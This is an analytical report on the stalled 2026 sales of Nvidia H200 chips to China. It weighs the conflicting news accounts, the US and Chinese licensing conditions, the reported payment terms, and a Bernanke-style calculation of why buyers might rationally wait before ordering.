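Reports disagree on whether Beijing set a quota for domestic purchases. Bloomberg's sources said on 23 January that Beijing would "encourage" such purchases as a condition of approval but had not set a number. *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported on 29 January that the first approvals came with a fixed 70:30 ratio of Nvidia to domestic products. Reuters' sources said that week that officials had not settled the conditions. No other outlet's January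 reporting gives the 70:30 figure, which may have been a proposal that MLex's sources mistook for a decision.

If the ratio applied to the number of chips, the limit would be:

H200s imported ≤ (70 ÷ 30) × domestic chips bought

If the requirement applied to the number of chips, importing 400,000 H200s would require buying about 171,000 domestic chips. If it applied to spending, the H200s would cost $10.8 billion at $27,000 each, and buyers would have to spend about $4.6 billion on domestic chips. The difference matters because a domestic chip may be much cheaper and less powerful than an H200.

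A shortage of domestic chips could also make a quota more restrictive than it seems. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says there were not yet enough domestic AI chips to meet local demand. Under a 70:30 ratio of H200s to domestic chips, a company that could get only 30,000 domestic chips could import at most 70,000 H200s, even if Washington had licensed more.

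### The argument in China over buying

Beijing's changes of course reflect a real disagreement. Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote the fullest survey of it in English, drawing on Chinese state media and commentary from people close to policymakers.

The argument for buying H200s is that Chinese companies have engineers and ideas but too little computing power, so they train models more slowly and can serve fewer users. *Securities Times*, a state-run financial newspaper, reported that chips like the H100 and H200 are still better suited to heavy training work. According to Wang and Delach, a *People's Daily* interview in July 2025 described the "H200" available to China as unable to train models with trillions of parameters. That chip was almost certainly the H20, since Washington did not allow H200 sales to China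 until December.

This is thin evidence for a camp in favour of buying, because the interview and the newspaper report acknowledge a shortage but do not recommend American chips. A *People's Daily* interview, apparently the same one, also warned against dependence on Nvidia's software and called for Chinese breakthroughs in chip design and manufacturing. Wei Shaojun is a clearer advocate. He said in an interview cited by MERICS that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure on AI research, even though he is vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association.

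Opponents worry most about depending on a supply that Washington can cut off, as it did with the H20. *Why U.S. chip policy on China is flawed and unstable* (2026), in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, made this case the day before Reuters reported the approvals. *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides of China-US*, a *South China Morning Post* article republished by The Star, reported that many online commentators called Trump's offer a Trojan horse. In the same article, Zhao Minghao, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, said the offer mainly aimed to slow China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry, which is close to what the policy's supporters in the White House were saying.

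Another objection is that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Chipmakers learn from large customers which faults to fix, and use sales revenue to pay for the next design. *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, names Cambricon and Moore Threads as companies that could lose market share just as they were starting to gain it. *Economic Daily* noted that domestic AI chips were already on official procurement lists.

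Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, its own software platform, and code written for CUDA has to be adapted to run on Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Every model a company builds on H200s therefore adds to the work of moving to Chinese hardware later, so buying H200s as a stopgap could make it harder to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Some commentators also cited the alleged "backdoors" in the H20 as a reason to keep Nvidia's chips out of sensitive systems.

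Wang and Delach conclude that much of the most authoritative commentary sees renewed dependence as the main danger. Beijing still approved purchases for companies that build leading models and could not get enough computing power at home. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, calls this a "reality check" for China's ambitions in AI chips. The approvals were narrow, and smaller companies with less urgent needs still faced pressure to buy Chinese chips. Delay also helped domestic chipmakers, because data centres that could not wait for H200s had to use other chips.

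## January 2026: Nvidia's payment terms and the buyers' reasons to wait

In January 2026 the US or Chinese government could still stop an H200 sale, so Nvidia and its Chinese customers had to settle who would lose money if that happened. Reuters reported that Nvidia wanted the customers to carry all of the risk, which Nvidia denied. The payment terms affected whether even a company that badly needed chips should order at once or wait.

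### The reported terms and Nvidia's denial

On 8 January Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Standard, that Nvidia was requiring Chinese customers to pay in full when they ordered H200s, with no option to cancel, get a refund or change the configuration afterwards. Its sources were two people briefed on the matter. One of them said Nvidia would accept commercial insurance or assets as collateral instead of cash in special circumstances. The same person said Nvidia had asked Chinese customers for advance payment before, but had sometimes accepted a deposit.

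The sources said Nvidia was protecting itself against a refusal by Beijing rather than Washington, though after the H20 charge of 2025 it had reason to worry about both.

On 13 January, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the company did not require upfront payment and "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026). Nvidia emailed the same denial to Tom's Hardware, which published it in *Nvidia fires back at rumors it will require upfront payment from clients*.

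The second half of that statement is compatible with part of the Reuters report. Nvidia could require full payment upfront, refuse to let customers change their minds, and still return the money if a government blocked delivery. The first half directly contradicts the report. Nvidia may have proposed strict terms and then dropped them, or a middleman may have asked for the money. NVIDIA's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026), which includes the company's annual report, notes that a significant share of revenue comes through a limited number of partners and distributors. Nobody has published a contract that would settle the matter.

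Nvidia had a motive for strict terms. NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in the same annual report, lists canceled or deferred customer orders among the risks to its inventory. Nvidia's manufacturing lead times have sometimes exceeded twelve months, and it may place component orders that it cannot cancel. On ordinary terms, Nvidia could be committed to its suppliers while its Chinese customers could still cancel. But Nvidia also had a motive to reassure those customers in public, so its denial is not decisive either, even though it is on the record and the Reuters sources are anonymous.

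The denial also does not define when a customer has "received" a chip. If Nvidia handed over a shipment in the United States and Chinese customs then refused it, Nvidia might regard the chips as delivered, and the customer would have paid for hardware it could not use. Chinese customs was blocking H200s that same week.

### Two million chips at $27,000

The figures for Chinese demand come from a Reuters report of 31 December 2025, which BNN Bloomberg republished as *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025). Two people told Reuters that Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, mostly for large internet companies. Nvidia had 700,000 chips in stock, enough to fill about a third of those orders. Around 100,000 of the chips in stock were GH200s, which combine the Hopper chip with an Nvidia central processor. Tom's Hardware gives the stock as just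 over 80,000, probably confusing it with the 40,000 to 80,000 chips that Nvidia planned to ship first.

Nvidia had asked its manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to make more H200s to supply the rest, according to a third source, who expected work to begin in the second quarter of 2026. The extra production was a risk for Nvidia, which was moving its production from Blackwell to Rubin and competing with Google and others for TSMC's limited capacity.

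Nvidia's indicative price of about $27,000 a chip would vary with order size and customer. In China, an eight-chip module would cost around 1.5 million yuan, compared with about 1.2 million for a module of H20s, so buyers would pay a quarter more for over six times the processing power. An H200 module cost more than 1.75 million yuan on the grey market, where chips are sold without Nvidia's authorisation. Some Chinese buyers were evidently willing to pay that price, which is about $31,500 a chip at the exchange rate implied by Nvidia's price.

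The $27,000 price probably included the 25% tariff owed to the US government, though the reports do not specify this. If Nvidia had added the tariff on top, the price would have been $33,750, which the sources would probably not have called a discount to the grey market. Nvidia warned in its annual report that it might be unable to pass on "all or any" of the tariff.

At $27,000 each, 2 million H200s would cost $54 billion, a quarter of Nvidia's total revenue for the year to January 2026. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if China allowed H200 sales. The whole budget would buy about 530,000 H200s, so several other companies would have needed budgets of that size for orders to reach 2 million.

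### What counted as an order

If Chinese companies had ordered 2 million chips by the end of December, it seems odd that they were reportedly placing no orders in February. The most likely explanation is that "order" covered more than binding purchase orders. It could also mean a conditional order, which lapses without approval, or just the number of chips a company told Nvidia it would like.

There is good evidence that the orders for 2 million chips were not binding. On 6 January, a week after the Reuters report, Huang said the H200 still had to go through the licensing process. Invezz's *Nvidia's China tightrope* quotes him as adding, "Once we get that done, I'm expecting the purchase orders to arrive". At the end of the month, he said Nvidia still had none. The reported payment terms also suggest that the orders were not binding. If customers had placed binding orders for 2 million chips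 on those terms, they would already have paid or provided security for about $54 billion, for chips that neither government had yet cleared.

Some of the 2 million may have been conditional orders. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 6 January that the US government was "working feverishly" on the company's licence applications, according to The Standard. If BIS already required a purchase order or equivalent contract with each application, at least some customers must have signed one, and Huang was not counting these documents as formal purchase orders. No published report divides the 2 million between conditional orders and stated demand.

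Buyers also had reasons to ask for a high number of chips. A company that asked for too few might need a second licence. When a supplier has only a third of what its customers want, each may also ask for more than it needs in the hope of getting a larger share. A demand for full payment would remove both incentives.

The mid-January figure of more than 1 million was only what Nvidia "had expected" to receive. Report's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* takes the figure from the *Financial Times*.

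| Reported | Number of H200s | Description | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | over 2 million | orders placed for 2026 | stated demand, perhaps with some conditional orders |
| 8 January | over 200,000 each | Alibaba and ByteDance "ready to order" | stated demand |
| 16 January | over 1 million | orders Nvidia had expected | seller's forecast |
| 28 January | over 400,000 | Beijing's permission for three companies | permission to buy |
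| 29 January | none | formal purchase orders, according to Huang | binding |

Nvidia announced only in March that it had purchase orders from Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia has received POs from Chinese customers*. So the orders withheld in February were binding purchase orders, and the buyers' demand for the chips need not have fallen.

### Why waiting can be rational

A company can want a chip, think the price is good, expect to be allowed to buy it and still be right not to order yet. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, worked out why in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a working paper whose journal version is Bernanke (1983). His investor has one project and cannot undo it. In each period the investor either commits or waits for more information. Waiting has a cost, such as lost output, but it also gives the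 investor a chance to avoid a mistake. Bernanke's rule is to commit now only if:

cost of delay > probability that news will show the commitment to be a mistake × expected size of that mistake

So an investment with a positive expected profit can still be worth postponing, because an investor who commits gives up the right to decide later, which has value. Bernanke compared this right to a financial option, which lets its holder buy something at a set price but does not oblige them to. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) developed the comparison into a general theory of how firms invest.

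Bernanke also found that, for a given cost of delay, only possible bad news affects the decision to invest now or wait. The chance of a better outcome is no reason to hurry, because an investor who waits can still take advantage of it. Even an investor who likes risk should wait if the expected benefit of waiting exceeds its cost.

Waiting makes sense only if the uncertainty is likely to shrink soon. In January 2026 that seemed likely, because Washington was processing licence applications and Bloomberg's sources expected Beijing to approve some imports that quarter.

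Bernanke illustrated the theory with an economy that imports energy and suddenly faces a cartel of energy exporters. Firms can build energy-intensive machines, which are most profitable if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving ones, which are most profitable if it lasts. For a while they may build neither, although both kinds would earn a positive return. Once the cartel looks permanent, they invest heavily in energy-saving machines. Chinese AI companies faced a similar choice between Nvidia's chips and domestic ones. Waiting was harder for them because their competitors were still training new models, but the example shows how a temporary pause can lead to a lasting commitment to the alternative.

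Under the terms Reuters described, an H200 order was hard to reverse because the buyer could not recover the payment. Companies can usually sell equipment they no longer want, but reselling these chips would be difficult even after delivery, because a US export licence covers a named customer and usually restricts who may use the chips.

### An illustrative calculation

An example using the reported price and otherwise invented numbers shows how much the payment terms matter. A chip costs $27,000 and is worth $36,000 to the buyer, a gain of $9,000. Waiting for the licence decision before ordering reduces that gain by a tenth, to $8,100. If the buyer orders first and the government refuses the licence, the buyer loses the whole payment.

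| | Licence granted | Licence refused |
|---|---|---|
| Order now | gain $9,000 | lose $27,000 |
| Wait, and order only if the licence is granted | gain $8,100 | no gain or loss |

Ordering early is therefore worth an extra $900 if the licence is granted, and costs $27,000 if it is refused. With p as the probability of approval, ordering now is better on average if:

p × $900 > (1 − p) × $27,000

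This is true only if p is above 27,000 ÷ 27,900, or about 97%. At a 90% chance of approval, ordering now has an expected gain of $5,400, compared with $7,290 from waiting.

In general, the threshold is L ÷ (L + D), where L is the loss if the licence is refused and D is the cost of delay if it is granted. If the buyer pays a 10% deposit and forfeits only that, L falls to $2,700 and the threshold falls to 2,700 ÷ 3,600, or 75%.

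An H200 sale needed the approval of two governments. A buyer who thought each had a 90% chance of approving, independently of the other, would put the chance of both approving at 81%. At those odds, whether the buyer should order immediately depended on the payment terms. It should order if it could lose only its deposit, but wait if it had to risk the full price.

Insurance would cost more than the expected benefit of ordering early, which is $810 a chip. With a 10% chance of refusal, an insurer would have to charge $2,700 a chip just to cover its expected losses. A buyer that posts collateral keeps its cash for now, but could still lose assets worth $27,000 a chip.

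The example's result depends heavily on the cost of delay, and a tenth of the gain may be too low. Nvidia's stock covered only a third of the reported demand, so a company that waited might have had to wait again for new production. If delay costs half the gain, or $4,500, the threshold falls from 97% to 86% when the buyer risks the full price, and from 75% to 38% when it risks a tenth of the price. The possible loss from delay is the best argument for ordering early, but it is weaker when competitors are waiting too, because a company loses its place in the queue only if others join it. In January Beijing was holding back all the large buyers.

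Other models give even stronger reasons to wait. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. For an H200, that would mean benefits of $54,000. The model does not apply directly, because its benefits and costs change continuously, whereas H200 buyers were mainly waiting for particular government decisions.

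### When the licence conditions are unknown

A licence's conditions can make a chip worth less to a buyer than the $36,000 used in the example so far. Nvidia warns in its annual report that licences may "impose burdensome conditions" on the installation, maintenance and use of its products, or contain financial requirements that customers cannot or will not meet. For instance, a cloud company that has to disclose its remote users may lose some of them, which would make each chip worth less to it.

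Suppose first that the buyer knows the conditions and that they reduce the chip's value to $31,500. The gain halves to $4,500, and a tenth of that is $450. Because the buyer has less to gain from starting early, it needs more confidence before ordering. The threshold rises to 98% if it risks the full price and to 86% if it risks a tenth of the price.

Conditions that the buyer does not yet know are worse, because they give it something else to learn by waiting. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a granted licence will have conditions so heavy that the chip is worth only $25,000. A buyer who has waited will simply decline. A buyer who has already ordered has to take the chip and loses $2,000. Given a licence, the expected benefit of ordering early is now:

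(0.8 × $900) − (0.2 × $2,000) = $320

The threshold rises to 99% if the full price is at risk and to 89% if a tenth of it is. If the chance of heavy conditions is one in three, the expected benefit becomes negative, so waiting is better even if the buyer is certain that the licence will be granted.

| Conditions in a granted licence | Threshold if refusal costs the full price | Threshold if refusal costs a tenth |
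|---|---|---|
| None that affect the chip's value ($36,000) | 96.8% | 75.0% |
| Known, reducing the value to $31,500 | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| One-in-five chance of a value of $25,000 | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| One-in-three chance of a value of $25,000 | waiting is always better | waiting is always better |

The last row still holds if a buyer loses no money when a licence is refused. Nvidia may have been telling the truth when it said customers did not have to pay for chips they never received. If so, fear of losing the payment cannot explain why they held back. They may still have feared the conditions Washington would set, provided that an order would have bound them to take the chips on those conditions.

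A contract could in principle protect the buyer from that too, by letting it withdraw if it disliked the licence. But the buyer would still have had to disclose information for the licence application, and it could not take that information back if the application failed. A Chinese company that signed early also risked annoying its own government.

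## February 2026: the US security review and the withheld orders

The *Financial Times* reported on 3 February 2026 that a US national security review was holding up H200 sales to China, nearly two months after Trump had announced them. The Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips in ways that undermined US security. Chinese customers were not placing orders with Nvidia until they knew whether they could get licences and on what conditions.

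The newspaper's sources were unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Reuters' *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* (2026) summarised the story that evening and noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Nvidia and the State Department had not answered requests for comment, which Reuters sent outside business hours.

There is good evidence that Nvidia had no firm Chinese orders at the time. Jensen Huang had told reporters so on the record five days earlier, and a Reuters source had said on 28 January that customers were not turning Beijing's approvals into purchase orders. The explanation for the missing orders has much less support. It comes only from the *Financial Times*' sources, who knew about an argument between government departments in Washington but did not necessarily know what buyers in Beijing and Hangzhou were thinking. Digital Watch's *US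 security process delays Nvidia chip sales* repeats the explanation but credits it to "people familiar with the discussions", who are almost certainly the same people.

Reuters' summary does not name the customers or give their number, so it is unclear whether every potential buyer was waiting or only the largest. It also does not mention any agreement among them to withhold orders.

### Washington's offer to ByteDance

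The next day Reuters published a story in which Washington seemed further along. Freifeld (2026), in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, reported that the administration was willing to let ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, buy H200s. The administration had said so about two weeks earlier, around 21 January, a week before the news that Beijing had approved ByteDance's purchases. But Nvidia had not accepted some of the conditions, including the know-your-customer requirement as drafted.

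Only one person told Reuters about the ByteDance offer. That person and two others said Nvidia was negotiating with the government over licences for Chinese companies in general, and Nvidia did not deny this in its reply to Reuters. The account of the negotiations is therefore much better supported than that of the offer.

A former Commerce official quoted in a fuller version of *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* described a procedure that might explain how Washington could have offered a licence in January when the State Department was still demanding tougher terms in February. Commerce usually sends a pending licence to the other departments with proposed conditions. Once they agree, it may send the conditions to the applicant, in effect asking whether the company can accept them. If the applicant suggests changes, those go back to the departments for their agreement.

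The State Department may therefore have accepted one set of conditions for ByteDance in January and then refused to loosen them when Nvidia objected. Alternatively, the department may have been objecting to applications for other customers. If the first explanation is right, Nvidia's bargaining caused part of the delay, because each change the company asked for needed new approval.

Commerce was probably the department more eager to approve the exports. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, though some or all of that pressure may have come later in the year.

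By 10 February the departments seem to have settled their differences. *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (Alper and Lawder, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a congressional hearing that the licence terms were "very detailed", that his department had worked them out with the State Department, and that Nvidia "must live with" them. If his account was accurate, only Nvidia and its customers had still not agreed. However, Lutnick had reason to present the terms as final if he wanted Nvidia to stop bargaining, so his remark does not prove that they were.

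Lutnick would not say whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the restrictions and referred the question to Trump. He also connected the H200 decision to rare earths and other critical minerals, whose supply China had used as leverage in the trade dispute, and said resolving those matters was up to the president. This meant the terms for buyers might change with the trade talks as well as the security review.

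Reuters' sources still expected Washington to allow the sales eventually, because Trump had personally approved them. One source thought at least some chips would reach China by the time Trump met Xi in April.

### The know-your-customer dispute

According to Reuters, the know-your-customer requirement was meant to keep the chips away from China's military. Reuters did not report the draft wording, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule describes Nvidia's duty in several ways, which gives an idea of what was open to dispute.

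The rule's binding text requires Nvidia only to pass on the customer's description of its screening procedures, which Nvidia can do without knowing whether the customer follows them. The preamble goes further and calls for Nvidia to certify, with supporting data, that the customer "will employ" rigorous procedures. Another part of the binding text requires Nvidia to confirm that no prohibited party "will be granted remote access" to the chips. To confirm this honestly, Nvidia has to predict what the customer will do with the chips for as long as the customer owns them.

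Military users are also hard to identify. The Institute for Security and Technology points to military-civil fusion, China's policy of combining civilian and military research and industry, which makes it harder to distinguish commercial users from military ones. Even if a customer gave Nvidia a complete and honest list of users, Nvidia might not know which of them worked for the armed forces.

Nvidia described itself to Reuters as an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply with the license conditions. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own", a spokesperson said. The company added that know-your-customer checks were important but "not the issue", and that the conditions had to be "commercially practical" or the market would keep moving to foreign alternatives.

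This only partly contradicts Reuters' source. Nvidia could accept customer checks in principle and still object to the way the draft described them. The source had also mentioned other conditions without naming them, and those may have mattered more. If Nvidia described its role truthfully, the Chinese companies were already part of the negotiation, since they would have to tell Nvidia what they could accept. They would then have known something about the proposed terms when they decided not to order.

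Nvidia's own legal risk, which it did not mention, was a good reason to be careful about the wording. In written testimony to Congress on 24 February, David Peters (2026), the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, said the maximum fine for a violation was twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. At $27,000 a chip, an unlawful sale of 10,000 H200s would be worth $270 million and could bring a fine of up to $540 million. Peters told Congress that the penalties were too low.

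He also listed recent cases. About two weeks before the hearing, while Nvidia was still negotiating, BIS had announced a $252 million settlement, the statutory maximum, with Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, for exports to a company on the Entity List. Exyte Management had paid $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies within a country. Exyte's penalty was small, but its failure to stop goods from moving after delivery is closer to Nvidia's problem. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's guide to the January rule, includes "certification risk" in its full title.

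The government had reason to want a strong promise from Nvidia, since an agency with little money for inspections will want the seller to do more of the checking. Peters wrote that illegal uses of American technology "plainly outpace our current resources", and his enforcement operation had received $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year. At the hearing, a congressman asked him about a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, probably in violation of US export controls. DeepSeek was one of the four companies whose H200 purchases Beijing had conditionally approved in January. Peters replied that chip smuggling was happening and was among his top priorities.

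Later events suggest that the checks were not very effective even after Washington began issuing licences. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report from November that Commerce had cleared a Beijing company, New Matrix, to assemble H200 servers, although its office was empty and it had ties to a blacklisted company, Wise Road. If that is right, the State Department had reason to worry in February, but tougher wording might not have helped, because even a detailed certification relies on information the customer supplies.

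### What the open terms meant for buyers

The know-your-customer requirement would burden a cloud company more than a company that ran only its own products on the chips, but the January rule left it unclear which companies count as cloud providers. Its preamble says that the customer must manage and limit infrastructure as a service, "including AI model training and inference". Infrastructure as a service usually means renting out machines. But a company that lets other businesses send questions to its AI model is selling inference, even if those businesses never control a chip. On a broad reading, it would have to disclose them as remote users. A licence could adopt that reading or rule it out, which for a company like ByteDance or Alibaba could determine whether it must disclose many thousands of business customers.

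The list of remote users raised a similar problem. The rule requires a company to list the remote users it intends to serve when it applies, but cloud companies gain new customers every day. If a licence required BIS's approval for each addition, the company might have to keep new customers off its H200s for weeks, or serve them with other chips. If the company only had to update the list occasionally, the burden would be mostly clerical.

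The Institute for Security and Technology writes that the licences restrict resale and re-export, so any buyer that bought too many chips, or decided to replace them with newer ones, might be unable to sell them legally.

Buyers also did not know how many chips Washington would allow. A company planning a cluster has to decide on power supply, buildings and networking before the chips arrive, and 5,000 H200s need a different plan from 50,000. If Washington approved only a fraction of an order, the buyer could end up with a cluster too small for the model it wanted to train, in a building designed for many more chips.

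The *Financial Times* described the purpose of the State Department's demands but not the demands themselves. They would have added to the conditions BIS had already published, so buyers had to assume that the final terms could be worse than those in the rule and had little reason to expect better ones. That risk was a reason to wait even for ByteDance, which was likely to get a licence and had Washington's offer, but no settled conditions.

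Withholding orders may also have helped to get better terms, because Nvidia was arguing that impractical conditions would lead to no sales, and signed Chinese orders would have weakened that argument. No source reports that customers held back for this purpose, and they had enough other reasons to wait.

### Four stages between an offer and a delivery

At the end of January, Huang said that the H200 licence was "being finalized". In the last week of February, a US official and Nvidia gave accounts of the sales' progress that appear to conflict.

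On 24 February Peters took questions from a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Reuters' *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026) quotes him as saying of the H200, "My understanding is that none so far", and takes him to mean that Nvidia had sold none to Chinese customers. The Sun Daily's *No Nvidia H200 AI chips sold in China despite eased US rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that none "have been sold". But according to Bloomberg, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove had asked how many H200s the government had approved for sale, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* concludes that Commerce had approved none.

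The next day Nvidia announced that it had a licence. According to its annual report, the government had granted it in February for "small amounts" of H200s for specific customers based in China, and the company had earned no revenue from H200 licences. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) notes that the licence came with the US inspection and the 25% duty. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the earnings call that "we do not know whether any imports will be allowed into China", as quoted by Ma (2026) in *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*. The company left China out of its forecast for data-centre computing revenue.

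If Peters meant that the government had approved no sales, his answer conflicts with Nvidia's, unless BIS issued the licence in the few hours between the two. He more likely meant completed sales or did not know about the licence. He ran enforcement, not licensing, and he qualified the answer as his "understanding". His written testimony did not mention the H200, so he was probably answering without notes.

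The other statements fit together once the stages of a sale are kept apart.

| Stage | What it requires | Position at the end of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence offered | Washington tells Nvidia the conditions on which it would approve a sale | Reached for ByteDance around 21 January, according to one unnamed source |
| Licence accepted and issued | Nvidia and the customer accept the conditions, and BIS issues the licence | Reached for small amounts and unnamed customers |
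| Chip sold | The customer commits to buy, and Nvidia fills the order | No completed sales, according to Peters; no revenue, according to Nvidia |
| Chip delivered | A US laboratory tests the chips, the importer pays the tariff, and Chinese customs admits the shipment | Not reached, and Nvidia did not know whether China would allow it |

In January, Huang described a licence somewhere between the first and second stages. Reuters' story of 4 February was also about the gap between those stages. Peters was most likely describing the third stage, and Nvidia's announcement covered the last three stages.

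The lack of revenue that Nvidia reported does not prove that customers were still withholding orders at the end of February. A company can have a purchase order but no revenue because it has not shipped anything yet. The January rule requires laboratory testing before export, so a licence issued in February could hardly have produced revenue by the 25th, even if the customer had ordered at once.

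Nvidia did not name the licensed customers, so outsiders could not tell whether ByteDance was among them. It also did not say whether it had accepted the know-your-customer requirement as drafted or persuaded the government to change it. Lutnick's comments two weeks earlier make it more likely that Nvidia accepted the requirement. But the small quantities suggest that the two sides may have agreed on a few easy cases and left the harder ones for later.

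### Was it Washington or Beijing?

The *Financial Times* attributed the missing orders to uncertainty about US licences. That explanation fits the timing. Beijing had been the main obstacle in mid-January, but by the end of the month it had given preliminary approval to four companies, all of which still needed an American licence. While the US government was deciding its applications, Nvidia also complained on the record that Washington's conditions were impractical, a risk it would probably not have taken over a minor problem.

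Reuters continued to blame the US process for the lack of shipments. Its story about Peters attributed the delay to "guardrails built into the process", and Tanna's *Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production After H200 Sales Blocked* used nearly the same words in early March. Both statements are unsourced background, so they show how Reuters understood the delay but are not new evidence about its cause.

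Beijing's limits could also have stopped the orders. Its approvals were preliminary, and it had not finished writing the conditions. Wang and Delach first describe approved customers failing to place orders because of restrictive Chinese licences, then discuss the State Department's review. The buyers were already holding back when the *Financial Times* reported the State Department's demands, which counts against the American explanation but does not rule it out. By 28 January, Washington's offer to ByteDance was about a week old and Nvidia had not accepted its terms, so the buyers may already have known the terms were in dispute.

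After Washington issued its first licence, Nvidia could not say whether China would admit the chips, which is better evidence for Beijing's role. If American terms had been the only obstacle, the licensed customers should have been free to go ahead. Licences had not led to many sales of the H20 either. Washington granted them in August 2025, and Nvidia had earned about $60 million under them by late January 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restrictions began. Washington had limited the quantities, but Beijing's opposition to the H20 is the likelier reason that sales were so low.

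American officials later blamed Beijing too. Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that the Chinese central government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted to keep investment in domestic industry, according to The Standard. He had an interest in saying so, since his own department had written the terms he told Nvidia to live with in February. But Kress had expressed the same doubt about Chinese imports, and Nvidia gains nothing by offending Beijing. The Standard also cites sources who said that disagreements over terms in both countries had held up the shipments.

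News organisations had much the same facts but disagreed about whether Washington or Beijing was holding up H200 sales. In early March, when Nvidia was reported to be moving production away from the H200, Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) explained that Washington had approved the sales and Beijing had restricted them, while Reuters pointed to the American guardrails. Tom's Hardware had blamed Beijing in late February, but it relied partly on Beijing's mid-January instruction to buy only in special circumstances, which the later approvals had at least partly superseded.

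Either the American terms or Beijing's would probably have been enough on their own to make buyers wait in early February. The *Financial Times*' explanation may therefore be correct but incomplete. Settling the US licence terms would have removed one reason to wait, but buyers would still have risked paying for chips that Chinese customs might turn away.

Determining whether the US terms or Beijing was holding back orders would require a buyer with final permission from only one government. No such buyer was publicly known in early February, when ByteDance had an offer from Washington and preliminary approval from Beijing. The customers covered by Nvidia's first licence came closer, because they had American permission while Beijing's position was still unclear. If they ordered as soon as they had that permission, the US terms had been the main obstacle, but if they kept waiting, the obstacle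 was more likely Beijing, although heavy licence conditions could also have put them off. Nvidia's statement of 25 February came too early to show which they did.

The two causes may also have been linked. A US licence that required Chinese cloud companies to give Washington their customer lists would give Beijing a security reason to refuse the chips. And if Chris McGuire was right in January that Beijing was delaying to win easier export approvals, Beijing's limits were partly a response to Washington's terms. Neither link is documented for February, but both are plausible, and in either case a buyer waiting for Beijing would also have been waiting for Washington.

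## March to December 2026: what became of the orders

Chinese customers ordered H200s within weeks of Nvidia's first US licence in February, but by early November most of the chips the US government had approved had not reached mainland China.

### March: orders follow the licences

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March, Jensen Huang said the company had export licences for multiple Chinese customers and purchase orders from many of them. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026) quotes him as calling this "new news". News organisations had reported earlier that month that Nvidia was moving production away from the H200, but Huang said it was restarting production of the chip.

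These orders are the best evidence that American terms had held buyers back in February, because Washington had since issued more licences and there are no reports that Beijing had softened its position. The timing is not conclusive, though. Some of the orders may have been signed conditionally for the licence applications and become firm when the licences were issued. Huang also gave no quantities and did not describe the terms. If customers could cancel when Chinese customs refused the chips, they risked little by ordering, whatever they thought Beijing would do.

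Nvidia took a bigger risk by restarting production. It had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of December, so making more was worthwhile only if it expected to sell more than its existing stock in China and elsewhere.

### May: ten licensed buyers and no deliveries

On 14 May Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026), a summary of the story, names Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com among them. Lenovo and Foxconn had approval as distributors. Each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, either from Nvidia or through an approved intermediary, but nobody had received any.

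By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. Reuters' sources said the Chinese companies had pulled back after government guidance, and that pressure was growing in Beijing to block the purchases or review them more strictly. The State Council, China's cabinet, had recently issued two regulations on supply-chain security, and officials were looking for foreign dependencies throughout the country's technology infrastructure.

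One of Beijing's objections was to the American terms. According to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026), Chinese officials feared that someone might tamper with the chips during the detour through the United States that lets Washington collect its 25%. Neither TechRepublic nor TrendForce cites any evidence of tampering, but an American laboratory does handle some of the chips, and the year before, Beijing had accused Nvidia of putting "backdoors" in the H20. The detour therefore gave Beijing a reason, or at least a pretext, to refuse the chips.

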